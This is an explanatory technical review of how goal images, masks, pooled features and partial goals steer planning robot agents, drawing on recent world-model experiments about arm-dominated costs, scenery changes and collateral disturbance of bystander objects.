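# Masked, object-centric and partial goals for agents that act from goal images

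## What does a goal image ask for, and what does it mean to ask for less?

A goal image shows how a scene should look when a task is done. Some robots and many simulated agents take their instructions in this form. A person supplies the image, and the agent compares it with its current camera view and acts until the two match. The person doesn't have to write a program or a reward function, and an image specifies positions that a sentence would leave vague. But the image also includes everything else in front of the camera, so it specifies the shadow on the table and the pose of the robot's arm as firmly as what the person cared about.

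In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) objected to goal images for this reason and trained a robot to follow hand-drawn line sketches instead. They left the robot arm out of the 500 example sketches they drew themselves. Other researchers keep the photograph but use only part of it as the goal. They mask regions of it, divide the scene into slots (ideally one vector for each object), or define the goal in terms of chosen objects and properties.

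Suppose a person wants a robot arm to move a mug from the left side of a table to the right. A fixed camera above the table has the arm in view, and a glass of water stands close to the mug's path. To make the goal image, the person moves the mug by hand, swings the arm out of the way, takes a photograph, and then puts the mug and arm back. By the time the robot starts, the sun has moved and the shadows have changed.

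### From two pictures to an action

*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent of this kind. It begins with an encoder, a neural network that turns an image into numbers. *DINO-WM* uses DINOv2, an encoder already trained on a large set of images, and keeps its weights fixed. The encoder takes in the current camera image and the goal image, divides each image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, and describes each patch with a vector of 384 numbers, called the patch features.

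In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small encoder from scratch that compresses the whole image into one vector, compared with 196 for the patch grid. This makes planning up to 48 times faster, but it also makes it harder for a designer to ask for less. The designer can give some patches in a grid less weight than others because the grid still records what is where. A single vector has no separate regions to weight, so the designer has to alter the image before encoding it.

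The second part is the world model, which predicts what the camera would show after an action. It takes the features of the last few frames and an action, and outputs features for the next frame, without having to draw the image. Zhou and colleagues trained theirs on recordings without rewards or task labels. For PushT, a simulated task in which a round pusher shoves a T-shaped block, they used 18,500 recordings. Training penalised the squared difference between the predicted features and those of the actual next frame. To look several steps ahead, the agent feeds each prediction back in with the next action. Errors accumulate with each step, as Maes and colleagues note, which is one reason to keep plans short and look at the table again often.

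The goal cost measures how far a predicted scene is from the goal image. Write $\hat z_T$ for the predicted features after the last of $T$ actions, $z_g$ for the features of the goal image, and $i$ for the number of a patch. The cost is the squared distance between the two:

$$C = \|\hat z_T - z_g\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{196} \|\hat z_{T,i} - z_{g,i}\|^2$$

The sum weights every patch equally. Suppose the arm covers thirty patches and the mug six, and a mismatch adds about the same amount in each patch. An arm in the wrong pose then adds about five times as much to the sum as a mug in the wrong place. Real features are less uniform than this, and only experiments can show how much the arm matters in practice. The robot planner in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) sums absolute differences instead of squared ones, which reduces the influence of the largest mismatches but still counts every patch.

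The planner looks for a sequence of actions with a low cost. All three systems use the cross-entropy method, a search by repeated guessing. With the settings that Maes and colleagues chose, it goes like this:

1. Draw 300 random action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. Run each sequence through the world model to get the predicted features at its end.
3. Compute the goal cost of each.
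4. Keep the 30 cheapest, and reset the mean and spread of the distribution to match theirs.
5. Go back to step 1, for up to 30 rounds on PushT and 10 on other tasks, and then carry out the plan at the centre of the distribution.

After acting, the agent takes a new camera image and plans again. Maes and colleagues execute the whole plan of 25 time steps before replanning, while the robots in *V-JEPA 2* execute only the first action. The search is not guaranteed to find the best plan, but more rounds of search help up to a point. In *When to Refine*, Huang (2026) counted 15 successes in 32 PushT trials with five rounds, 30 with fifteen and 29 with thirty.

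The goal cost is the planner's only information about what the person wants, and it is computed from the predicted scene at the end of the plan. Two plans that end in the same picture therefore get the same goal cost, even if in one the agent carries the mug around the glass and in the other it shoves the glass aside and later drags it back.

Agents like this now do well on simple scenes. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached 98% success on PushT and 87% on OGBench-Cube, in which a simulated arm places a cube. *V-JEPA 2* tested real robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. Given two intermediate goal images, the arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials.

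A goal-conditioned policy is a network that takes the current image and the goal image and outputs the next action directly, without a search. It is usually trained by imitation in hindsight, which treats a later frame of a recording as the goal and trains the network to reproduce the actions that led there. The sketch-following robot of Sundaresan and colleagues and Octo are both policies. *V-JEPA 2* used Octo as a comparison, and Octo completed the same cup task in 15% of trials. The two systems differ in training data and much else, so the gap between their results can't be attributed to planning alone. The single model in *LeWAM* (2026) can either output actions directly or plan by scoring sampled actions with its own predictions.

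If only part of a goal image should count, a designer using a planner can rewrite the goal cost after training and leave the world model unchanged. A policy has no explicit cost to rewrite, so the designer has to mark the important part of the image in the policy's input, and the policy must have learned during training how to use that marking.

### Goals as sets of end states

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), a reinforcement learning paper, pairs each goal $g$ with a test $f_g$ on states of the world, where $f_g(s) = 1$ if the state $s$ satisfies the goal and $0$ if it does not. The agent may end in any state that passes, so a goal amounts to a set of acceptable end states. If the test is $s = g$, only one state passes. But the test may also check some properties and ignore others. If a state is a point $(x, y)$ and the test checks only $x$, every point on a vertical line passes.

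A whole-image goal accepts little more than a single state. We can turn the goal cost into a test by accepting every state whose cost is below a small tolerance. To pass, the scene must match the photograph almost exactly, with the mug on the right, the glass in its place, the arm parked and the lighting unchanged. More than one state passes because the tolerance allows small differences and because the camera doesn't capture everything, such as the temperature of the coffee or a coin behind the mug.

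A partial goal accepts every state that agrees with the picture on the chosen parts. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, give a compact definition for agents that receive the state as a list of numbers. The person supplies a reference state $g$ and a query $q$, a list of ones and zeros of the same length. The goal is the set

$$\mathcal{G}(g,q) = \{\, s' : q \odot s' = q \odot g \,\}$$

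where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The reference state supplies the values and the query determines which of them count. If the list for the table held the mug's position, the glass's position and the arm's pose, then a query with ones only at the mug's position would accept every arrangement with the mug in the right place. A query of all ones brings back the full-state goal. Switching an entry off can only enlarge the set, so to ask for less is to accept more end states. (With continuous quantities exact equality is hopeless, and Vélez García and colleagues accept any state within a tolerance.)

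Their experiments show that over-specified goals reduce success. They trained five learning algorithms on simulated manipulation tasks in which success depends only on the objects. When training goals were full states, including gripper, arm pose and velocities, average success was 24.5%. When they varied the query during training and then specified only the objects, it rose to 55.0%. In one successful run, an agent with full-state goals still estimated its distance to the goal as close to the maximum while the cube was arriving at its target, because the rest of the state did not match. In a point-maze control task, where the state contains almost nothing irrelevant, the two kinds of training scored 47.2% and 47.5%. This is good evidence that the gain comes from dropping the irrelevant numbers. The gain doesn't automatically carry over to images, because a photograph lacks the separate entry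 for the cube's position that a query can switch on in a state vector.

Classical planning, which searches over symbolic descriptions of the world, has stated its goals partially for half a century. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, described a problem solver for a robot that moves boxes around. It represents a situation as a list of facts, such as these:

- ATR(a): the robot is at location a.
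- AT(B, b): box B is at location b.
- AT(C, c): box C is at location c.

(They called such a list a "world model". The term now usually means a learned predictor, as above.) To express the task of getting both boxes to location a, they wrote

$$\text{AT}(B, a) \wedge \text{AT}(C, a)$$

and counted the problem as solved once the program reached a situation in which this formula holds. The robot's own location is in the list of facts but not in the goal, so the robot may finish anywhere. A goal can be looser still. In a technical note from the year before, Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, rendered "push a box to place b" as a formula that any box at b satisfies.

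Ståhlberg and Geffner (2025) keep this convention in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL*, where a goal state is any state $s$ that contains all the goal facts, $\mathcal{G} \subseteq s$. They also compared ways of setting practice goals for a learning agent, and goals built from some of the original goal's facts worked better than goals that copied an entire state. In *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?*, He, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had vision-language models write such goals. Given photographs of a scene and an instruction in ordinary language, the models wrote out the objects, the starting facts and a goal formula, and a classical solver found the plan. This worked much better than having the same models write the plan directly.

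In the table example, the STRIPS goal would be a single fact, AT(mug, right). A whole-image goal is more like a complete list of facts about the photographed scene, including its shadows.

In STRIPS, each action has a description of what it changes, and Nilsson and Fikes let the program assume that every fact the description does not name stays true. Without this assumption, the program would have to prove again after every move that each box was still where it had been, a difficulty researchers call the frame problem. The assumption lets the planner predict that the glass will stay put when the robot merely crosses the room, but it does not make the planner prefer plans in which the glass stays put. If the shortest plan includes an action that knocks the glass over, and the mug ends on the right, the problem counts as solved.

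### Changes to the picture and changes to the table

Four terms keep the cases apart.

- A *requested change* is a difference between the starting scene and the goal that the person wants. Here, the mug goes from left to right.
- An *incidental difference* is a difference between the starting scene and the goal image that nobody asked for, such as the moved shadows and the parked arm.
- A *collateral change* is a change that the agent causes to something nobody asked it to change. The robot might knock the glass over, or slide it ten centimetres.
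- A *bystander* is an object in the scene that is no part of the request. The glass is a bystander whether or not anything happens to it.

The same difference between two pictures can be incidental under one request and required under another. The parked arm is an incidental difference because the person only moved it out of the way. In the cup task of *V-JEPA 2*, the first intermediate goal image shows the object in the robot's grip, and the gripper's position is most of what that image is meant to specify. PushT, as Zhou and colleagues set it up, requires both the pusher and the block to reach their target positions, so a whole-image goal suits the task. The pixels alone don't show which differences matter, so that information has to come from the person or whoever defined the task.

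Here is how four possible end states fare if the goal is the whole image, and if it is the mug's position alone.

| End state | Whole-image goal | Mug-only goal | Is the person content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on the right, glass upright in its place, arm as photographed | accepted | accepted | yes |
| Mug on the right, glass upright in its place, arm elsewhere | rejected | accepted | yes |
| Mug on the right, glass knocked over, arm as photographed | rejected | accepted | no |
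| Mug on the left, glass upright in its place, arm as photographed | rejected | rejected | no |

Neither goal matches the last column. The whole-image goal excludes a good result only because of the arm's pose, while the mug-only goal includes results that should be excluded.

The two errors have different origins, so fixing one need not fix the other. Incidental differences come from the goal image and can be found by comparing it with the current view before the robot moves. Collateral changes depend on how the agent acts. Given the same image and request, one plan may knock the glass over and another may not. Masking out the shadows and the arm stops the agent from trying to reproduce them, but it doesn't protect the glass. A separate penalty for disturbing other objects would protect it, though the agent would still try to reproduce the parked arm.

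Narrowing the goal to the mug so that incidental differences are ignored can make collateral changes more likely. The photograph shows the glass upright, so under a whole-image goal a fallen glass raises the cost, which steers the planner somewhat away from plans that knock it over. A goal that covers only the mug loses this unintended protection. A designer could add the glass to the goal by name, but would then have to decide whether to add the spoon and the sugar bowl too.

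The whole-image goal also protected the glass imperfectly. The person wants the glass to stay as the robot found it, which is a relation between the start and the end of the task. The goal image shows only the end, with the glass where it stood when the person took the photograph. If someone has since had a drink and put the glass down a little further back, a whole-image planner can lower its cost by moving the glass to the photographed spot, so an incidental difference leads to a collateral change.

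## How much does a whole-image goal depend on things nobody asked to change?

The arm in the table scene contributes more to the goal cost than the mug does, by a rough count of patches. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) measured the imbalance in Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and pushes objects.

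### The exchange rate between hand and object

In an ordinary recording the arm and the object move together, which makes it hard to tell how much of the distance between two frames comes from each. Sakib and colleagues separated them with inverse kinematics, a calculation of the joint angles that put the hand at a chosen point. This let them place the arm and the object independently and compare two errors. In one, only the hand is out of place, by 5 cm. In the other, only the object is off target, by the task's success threshold, which is the largest error that still counts as success. They call the ratio the exchange rate:

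$$\text{exchange rate} = \frac{\text{image distance when only the hand is 5 cm off}}{\text{image distance when only the object is off by its success threshold}}$$

If the rate is 10, moving the hand by 5 cm adds ten times as much to the planner's cost as leaving the object at the edge of what counts as success. At any rate above 1, a planner lowers the cost more by correcting a small hand error than by finishing the task. Sakib and colleagues took the median over 30 placements in each of eleven tasks. Two of these tasks only require the arm to reach a position, so a high rate does no harm there. The other nine require it to move an object.

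| What the distance compares | Exchange rate on the nine object tasks |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 6.3 to 35 |
| DINOv2, SigLIP or V-JEPA 2 features | roughly 2 to 14 |
| CLIP features | 1.0 on the plate-sliding task, 1.9 to 16 on the other eight |

The CLIP and SigLIP encoders learned from images paired with text, while V-JEPA 2 learned from video. The figures depend on the 5 cm choice and on how strict each task's threshold is, so they aren't fixed properties of the encoders. But the direction is the same in every case except CLIP on plate-sliding, where the two errors count equally. Learned features reduce the imbalance without removing it. This is a little disappointing, because the dominance of large objects such as the robot arm was a reason to abandon pixel distances, as *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) recounts.

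In real pairs of start and goal frames, the patches showing the robot fill about half the image and account for 72 to 79% of the squared distance. The object and everything else in view account for at most 28%.

The features still contain the object's position. Sakib and colleagues fitted a linear readout, a weighted sum, to the same frozen DINOv2 features, and it located the object with an error of 0.14 to 0.77 times the success threshold. So the encoder records the position precisely enough to judge the task, and the information is lost when the goal cost adds up the differences. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found a similar gap in a two-room navigation task with no arm. A linear readout recovered the agent's position almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.992$), but the squared distance between features correlated only weakly with the true distance ($r = 0.43$). A designer of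 partial goals may therefore be able to keep the encoder and change what the cost measures.

### Planning with perfect predictions

Sakib and colleagues tested whether a lopsided cost function is still good enough for planning. They ran JEPA-WM, a published planner that uses DINOv2 patch features, on six of the object tasks with 12 episodes each. They replaced its learned world model with a copy of the simulator, so every prediction was exact, but the planner solved none of the 72 episodes.

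The agent did well on two control tasks, closing a drawer in 100% of episodes and reaching past a wall in 96%, so the search worked. The predictions could not be at fault either, which leaves the goal cost as the remaining explanation.

A likely explanation is that the final goal image shows the arm in its final pose, so the planner can remove most of the cost by sending the arm straight there without touching the object. To move the object, the arm would first have to detour to reach it, and the cost may rise during the detour. In the table scene, the robot would park its arm as shown in the goal image and leave the mug on the left. Similarly, when the goal was 150 steps away on PushT, LeWorldModel's planner often parked the pusher and left the block behind. Given two PushT states, the feature distance correctly picked the one with more progress on the block only 54% of the time, barely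 better than chance.

Sakib and colleagues then tried other goal costs on the same DINOv2 features, still with exact simulation. TEMPO, a learned estimate of how much time separates two scenes, also solved none of the object tasks, because the arm's travel time dominates that estimate too. A cost trained with the simulator's own state labels averaged 11% success, all of it from plate-sliding. A third cost scored the distance from hand to object before contact and the distance from object to target after contact. When they trained it on states that the planner had visited, it solved 56% of episodes after one round of training and 68% after two, although success at opening a drawer fell from 83% to 25% in the second round.

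This third cost is close to a partial goal, because after contact only the object's position counts. A cost on the object alone may not be enough. Until some sampled plan touches the object, all plans leave it where it is and get the same score, so the score can't guide the hand towards it. The hand-to-object term gives better scores to plans that bring the hand closer to the object.

When Sakib and colleagues replaced the simulator with the learned world model again, success with this cost function fell to near zero because the model's predictions were too coarse to resolve fine contact. Narrowing the goal to the object makes the planner rely on predictions of the object, which may be the model's weakest because the object moves only when something touches it, while the arm is large and follows commands directly.

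### Aiming at a nearby recorded frame

The main alternative to partial goals is to keep the whole-image cost function and change the goal image. In the same 72 episodes, Sakib and colleagues replaced the final goal image with a frame from a recorded demonstration of the same episode, always 20 steps ahead of the current step. They did not change the cost function, the search or the exact simulation. The planner now solved 65 episodes, 6 of 12 on the pushing task and 59 of 60 on the rest.

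This works because each target frame shows the arm in a pose that the task needs. In a recording of the robot moving the mug, the first target frame might show the hand next to the mug, a later one the fingers closed around it, and a still later one the mug in the air. The cost still depends mostly on the arm, but a planner that matches the arm closely will repeat the recorded motion, and the mug will move as it did in the recording. The intermediate goal images in *V-JEPA 2*'s cup task helped the planner in a similar way.

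Sakib and colleagues present the 65 successes as an upper bound. A robot that already had a demonstration of the exact episode would hardly need to plan. Their usable method, Graph Anchors, looks for suitable frames in the recordings that trained the world model:

1. Encode every fifth frame of the recordings.
2. Link consecutive frames of the same recording, and link frames from different recordings if their features nearly match.
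3. Find the frames most similar to the current view and to the goal image, and compute the shortest path between them.
4. Aim the planner at a frame a few moves ahead on that path, act, and repeat from the new view.

For tasks with contact, a jump between recordings counts as three recorded steps. Without this penalty, the path often jumps between recordings in the middle of a push. The typical jump shifts the PushT block by 22 pixels, and no recorded push produces that shift. On PushT goals 150 steps away, LeWorldModel's planner succeeded in 5% of trials when it aimed at the final image and 30% when it aimed at nearby frames. Success rose to 71% once the paths favoured recorded transitions and the planner used closer targets and shorter plans.

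Unlike a partial goal, the method doesn't require anyone to mark or name an object, or to retrain the encoder or the world model. It also fixes a problem that masking can't. In the navigation tasks, with the goal only six recorded moves away, the whole-image distance picked the better of two neighbouring positions just 50 to 59% of the time. Raw pixels and five learned encoders all showed this decline. Walls lie between the agent and the goal in these tasks, and hiding part of the picture does not help the planner get around them.

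The main requirement is recordings that cover the route. In one maze, 1% of the recordings was enough for 63% success, but tasks involving contact are more demanding. On OGBench-Cube, where success depends only on the cube, Graph Anchors raised success from 19% to 39%. Anchored Planning, which follows a segment of a single recording, reached 53%, though it needs the number of steps to the goal in advance. Many failures on this task came before the arm touched the cube, and a recorded route doesn't produce a delicate grasp if the world model fails to capture the first contact.

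Using nearby frames as intermediate goals doesn't make the final goal any less demanding. Once the goal is only a few moves away, the planner aims at the original image again, including the parked arm and the old shadows. The intermediate frames are whole images too, so if the glass stood somewhere else in the recordings, its current position would count as an error in each of them. If good recordings exist and the only problem is that the robot never moves the object, nearby frames look like a better first choice than a mask, but they don't help someone who wants the robot to ignore part of the picture.

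The recordings also have to look like the scene in front of the camera. When Sakib and colleagues built a graph from a second maze dataset, they rendered it with the same simulator settings and checked that the pixels matched. A real kitchen may no longer match its recordings, for example because it has new wallpaper.

### Repainted rooms and other scenery

In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) trained eight types of agent to find a particular object, such as a bed or a fridge, in simulated houses. To test how much changes in appearance matter, they put each agent in copies of its training house with the same floor plan, object positions and starting points, and changed one aspect of the appearance at a time.

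| What changed | Mean success over the eight agent types |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 |
| Clutter added | 0.94 |
| Lighting | 0.92 |
| Appearance of other objects | 0.90 |
| Sky | 0.89 |
| Appearance of the goal object | 0.86 |
| Surfaces of walls, floors and ceilings | 0.66 |

Repainting reduced success by far the most, from 0.96 to 0.87 in one house and from 0.90 to 0.32 in another. Each house had only one new paint job, so it's hard to say why the drops differed. The most robust agent planned with frozen DINOv2 features. Its success fell from 0.99 to 0.89 when only the surfaces changed, and to 0.83 when everything changed together.

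The experiment shows that changing the scenery can ruin an agent's behaviour while the task stays the same, but it is only indirect evidence about goal images. The agents learned from rewards and never received a goal image, so the experiment did not test the effect of comparing observations with one. Each agent also trained in a single house with the goal in a fixed place, and may have used the walls to work out where it was. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that missing landmarks may explain part of the drop in performance.

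Planners that do use goal images can also fail when the scenery changes. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) recoloured only the canvas behind the PushT pieces. LeWorldModel's success rate dropped from 50.8% to 6%, and DINO-WM's from 20% to 10%. In *JEPA-Bisim* (2026), DINO-WM lost an average of 21.5% of its success in a maze task across five background changes, but only 7.8% when the training recordings included random backgrounds. This suggests that much of the loss came from giving the encoder and world model unfamiliar images, and only part of it from the goal cost.

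*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) reports milder results. DINO-WM stayed close to its normal success on OGBench-Cube when the floor colour, camera angle and lighting changed. LeWorldModel, which has no pretrained encoder, fell nearly to the level of random actions when the background colour or camera angle changed. Random actions already succeed 48% of the time in that test, so it is poor at detecting small losses. On PushT, a new background colour was hard for every model tested. Pretrained features seem to protect somewhat against changed scenery, but the exchange rates show that they protect much less against a changed arm pose.

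Training on scenes with distractors doesn't fully solve the problem, however. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *World Models with Configurable Perception*, added moving look-alikes of the target object to three simulated tasks and left the goal and the target's own motion unchanged. Even when they trained the models on scenes with eight look-alikes, existing planners kept only 42% of the success they had in clean scenes. A planner whose encoder also received a description of the task in words kept 84%. Some of the loss must come from the difficulty of predicting so many moving objects, but the comparison favours telling the agent what matters over only training it on more varied scenes.

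Goal-conditioned policies can learn the same dependence in training, because a hindsight goal comes from the same recording as the actions and shares its background. In *Attacca*, Seo and Yoon (2026) argue that a policy can then use the background as a shortcut, even when a mask marks the target in the goal image. To prevent this in their Minecraft agent, they paired each demonstration with a goal image from a different world that showed the same kind of target.

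## Does masking the goal image make the agent attend to the right object?

If the arm counts for too much in the goal cost, the simplest repair is to stop counting it. At the exchange rates that Sakib and colleagues measured, a hand 5 cm out of place can cost more than a failed task. A goal mask does this by giving weight only to the patches that show the object:

$$C_w = \sum_i w_i \,\|\hat z_i - z_{g,i}\|^2$$

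Here $w_i$ is the weight of patch $i$, and $\hat z_i$ comes from the candidate image (the scene at the end of a candidate plan). When every weight is 1, this is the whole-image cost.

The formula doesn't settle where the weights come from. The mug is on the right in the goal image and usually somewhere else in the candidate image, so different patches show it in the two. Write $m^g_i$ for the fraction of patch $i$ that the object covers in the goal image, and $m^c_i$ for the fraction it covers in the candidate image. A designer can then choose between these weights:

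- $w_i = m^g_i$ counts the place where the object should be.
- $w_i = m^c_i$ counts the place where the object would end up.
- $w_i = m^g_i + m^c_i$ counts both places.

Whichever weights the designer picks, the cost still compares each patch with the patch at the same place in the other image. It is also possible to compare the object with itself, wherever it is. Pooling averages the features over the patches that the object covers, once for each image, and compares the averages:

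$$\bar z_c = \frac{\sum_i m^c_i \hat z_i}{\sum_i m^c_i}, \qquad \bar z_g = \frac{\sum_i m^g_i z_{g,i}}{\sum_i m^g_i}, \qquad C_{\text{pool}} = \|\bar z_c - \bar z_g\|^2$$

A still simpler cost uses only the masks, without the features. It is the distance between the centres of the object's mask in the two images, $\mu_c$ and $\mu_g$: $C_{\text{centre}} = \|\mu_c - \mu_g\|$.

### A row of ten patches

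In a simplified example, the image is a row of ten patches, and an object covers exactly one of them. The object is at patch 2 in the starting image and at patch 8 in the goal image, and the two images are otherwise identical. The encoder gives each patch a single number, 1 if it shows the object and 0 if it shows bare table.

Suppose a plan moves the object to patch 5. At patch 5 the candidate image has a 1 and the goal image a 0, which adds 1 to the unmasked cost. At patch 8 it is the other way round, which adds another 1. The remaining eight patches match, so the cost is 2. But it was also 2 before the object moved, and it would be 2 with the object at patch 7. Here are all the costs for each place where a plan might leave the object:

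| Cost | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Weights from the goal image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weights from the candidate image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Weights from both images | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Pooled features without position | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled features with position | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 |
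| Distance between mask centres | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The patchwise costs stay flat until the object reaches its goal, with or without a mask. A mask would remove the arm from the sum if the example had one, but it can't make the cost lower when the object is at patch 7 than when it is at patch 3. This is worse than the problem with object-only costs in the previous section, where all plans tied until one of them touched the object, because here they tie even while the object is moving towards its goal.

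Pooling the bare features doesn't work, because the pooled number is 1 in both images wherever the object is, so the cost is zero before the robot acts. The falling row in the table requires a second number for each patch that records its position, equal to a tenth of the patch number. An object at patch 5 then has the features (1, 0.5) and the object in the goal image has (1, 0.8), so the cost is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The second number doesn't change the patchwise costs, because they compare patch 5 with patch 5 and the two 0.5s cancel.

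Real images are less clear-cut because an object can cover several patches, and it starts to lower a patchwise cost once it overlaps its goal position. The encoder also mixes information between patches, so an object can change the features of its surroundings. Experiments are needed to show whether the flat stretch matters in practice.

### Taking the unmasked cost apart

Liu and Ding (2026), in *DOCK*, compared all of these costs in simulated kitchens. They executed each candidate plan in the simulator and scored the resulting image, so that prediction errors would not affect the comparison.

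They began with the unmasked cost on features from DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. They took 360 states from tasks that involve reaching for, picking up and placing objects, and executed 300 action sequences from each state. Then they split the cost according to what each patch showed:

| Region | Share of the cost |
|---|---|
| Background | 64% |
| Robot | 33% |
| Object | 2.8% |

The encoder mixes information between patches, so some of what it records about the robot may end up in the patches around it. Because the split is by patch position, that information would count as background. This could help explain why the background's share is so large even though the robot is what moves.

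A planner chooses by differences between candidates, so each region's contribution to those differences matters even more. The object accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in the score. In the 87 states where some candidates succeeded and others failed, a successful candidate had a lower cost than a failed one 51% of the time, where chance is 50%.

The test was hard for any cost that depends on the object. In 59 of the 60 states from pure placement tasks, the robot wasn't touching the object, and in a typical one of these states, the object's final distance from its goal differed by only 6.7 mm between the best and worst candidates. A low share of the variation is expected if the object hardly moves.

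### Seven costs on 21 placement tasks

Liu and Ding's comparison of masks avoids this problem because each of its 21 tasks starts with the object already in the gripper. The robot then has to carry the object to the place shown in a goal image. They rendered every scene with and without the robot, which shows how a cost function behaves when the arm is not in the image.

They measured two things. The rank correlation compares the order in which a cost puts 300 candidate plans with the order of their true distances from the goal, so 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the number of tasks solved, the planner used the cost for six rounds of planning and acting, and a task counted as solved if the object ended within 15 cm of its goal. These are the results with DINOv3 features:

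| Cost | Correlation, robot hidden | Solved, robot hidden | Correlation, robot visible | Solved, robot visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.045 | 8 | 0.200 | 3 |
| Weights from the goal image | −0.002 | 8 | 0.064 | 2 |
| Weights from the candidate image | −0.078 | 2 | −0.012 | 3 |
| Weights from both images | −0.011 | 3 | −0.032 | 1 |
| Pooled features | 0.346 | 9 | 0.114 | 5 |
| Distance between mask centres | 0.868 | 9 | 0.452 | 8 |
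| Learned position readout (DOCK) | 0.915 | 15 | 0.435 | 12 |
| True distance, from the simulator | 1.000 | 15 | 1.000 | 15 |

Weighting the patches by a mask didn't reliably help. With the robot hidden, the agent solved as many tasks with weights from the goal image as with no mask, and far fewer with the other two kinds of weights. With the robot visible, where a mask ought to be most useful, no kind of weights did better than no mask. Results were similar with the encoder of V-JEPA 2's robot planner. With the robot hidden, the agent solved six tasks without a mask and two to four with weighted patches.

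Weights from the goal image did help somewhat in choosing a single plan. In Liu and Ding's tests with the robot hidden, these weights led to a better first plan than the unmasked cost in five of seven encoder set-ups. With the robot visible, this fell to three of seven. With the robot hidden, weights from the candidate image led to the worst first plan of all the feature costs in every set-up. One possible reason is that they reward any spot where the goal image happens to look like the object, such as a red curtain behind a red mug.

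The unmasked cost solved eight tasks despite a correlation of almost zero. The row of ten patches suggests that the cost detects when the object has reached its goal and little else. The first round of candidates supports this. Only four of the 21 tasks had any candidate that brought the object within 15 cm of its goal, and with the robot hidden, the unmasked DINOv3 cost picked a successful candidate in all four.

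The distance between mask centres ranks the plans much better. With the robot hidden, planning with it solved only one more task than planning with the unmasked cost, but the object ended 19 cm from its goal on average instead of 41 cm. With the robot visible, it solved eight tasks instead of three. One weakness is that it doesn't capture depth, since two objects at different distances from the camera can have the same centre in the image. Liu and Ding also tried using the size of the mask to estimate depth, which solved ten tasks with the robot hidden but only seven with it visible. Size may mislead when the arm is in the picture because a half-covered object looks smaller and so seems further away.

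A goal cost based on mask centres also leaves out whatever lies between the object and its goal. In the two-room navigation task that Singh studied, a cost learned from the number of frames between two scenes estimated distance less accurately than the best position estimate did ($r = 0.82$ against $0.99$). It was still better for planning, because it assigned a 24% higher cost to crossing the wall between the rooms. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) also builds obstacles into its goal cost, using transport costs between slot masks.

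### Learning where the object is

DOCK's own cost starts from the pooled features and adds a small network, $f$, that turns them into three coordinates. Liu and Ding trained it without anyone labelling positions. While a robot holds an object firmly, the object moves with the gripper, and the robot can calculate the gripper's movement from its joint angles. They recorded 9,951 trajectories of a simulated arm carrying objects around and extracted about 404,000 pairs of frames. For each pair, training pushed the difference between the two sets of coordinates towards the measured movement. The goal cost is then a distance in metres:

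$$C = \ell\,\|f(\bar z_c) - f(\bar z_g)\|, \qquad \ell = 0.1 \text{ m}$$

They also trained the last eight layers of the encoder, together with a second network that predicts how the object's features change when the robot acts.

With the resulting cost, the planner solved 15 tasks with the robot hidden, as many as with the true distance. Most of the gain seems to come from the readout. With the encoder frozen and only the added networks trained, the correlation was still 0.88 and the planner solved 14 tasks. So the frozen features contain the object's position, as Sakib and colleagues found with their linear readout, but a plain distance between pooled features mostly reflects other things. Training the encoder mattered more with the robot visible, where it raised the number of solved tasks from 8 to 12, although none of the training images showed a robot.

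In one of the 21 goal images, the object is hidden. DOCK then has no mask to pool over and no goal position to aim for, so it abstains. The robot stays still and the task counts as a failure. A second set of ten tasks also had hidden goals, one with the robot hidden and two with it visible. In the table scene, this would happen if the person parked the arm in front of the mug before taking the photograph. Staying still seems right in that case, because the photograph doesn't show where the mug should go. A whole-image cost could still be computed, and the planner would move the arm to match its parked position.

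If the weights come from the candidate image, they all become zero when the object is hidden in that image, so a plan that hides the object would score best. To prevent this, Liu and Ding penalised such candidates under the mask-centre and learned costs, and ranked them by whole-image distance when testing weighted patches.

The match with the true distance is less impressive because the training data came from the same 21 scenes, and Liu and Ding used the benchmark's candidate and goal positions to decide where to collect more data. Tests in new kitchens are fairer. On ten tasks with new objects, the learned costs reached correlations of 0.70 to 0.84, but the best solved only five or six tasks, while pooled frozen features solved four. On nine tasks with new categories of object, the best learned cost solved six and pooled frozen features solved three. When the robot was visible, no learned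 cost solved more than three tasks in either set.

The 15 cm threshold is also generous for putting down a mug. If the glass stands that close to the mug's goal, a mug that lands on the glass could count as a success. Each task has one target and one goal image, so the experiment doesn't cover requests involving several objects.

The masks came from the simulator, so they always marked the right object with an exact outline. The study therefore didn't test how segmentation errors affect the costs, but it does show that even a perfect mask guides the agent poorly if the cost only compares patches at the same position in each image.

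### When the predictions are wrong

The simulator also supplied the futures, whereas a robot in a real kitchen has to use its world model's predictions. With the simulator's futures, V-JEPA 2's planner solved six of the 21 tasks when the robot was hidden and three when it was visible. When Liu and Ding ran the planner with its own predictor, it solved one task with the robot hidden and none with it visible.

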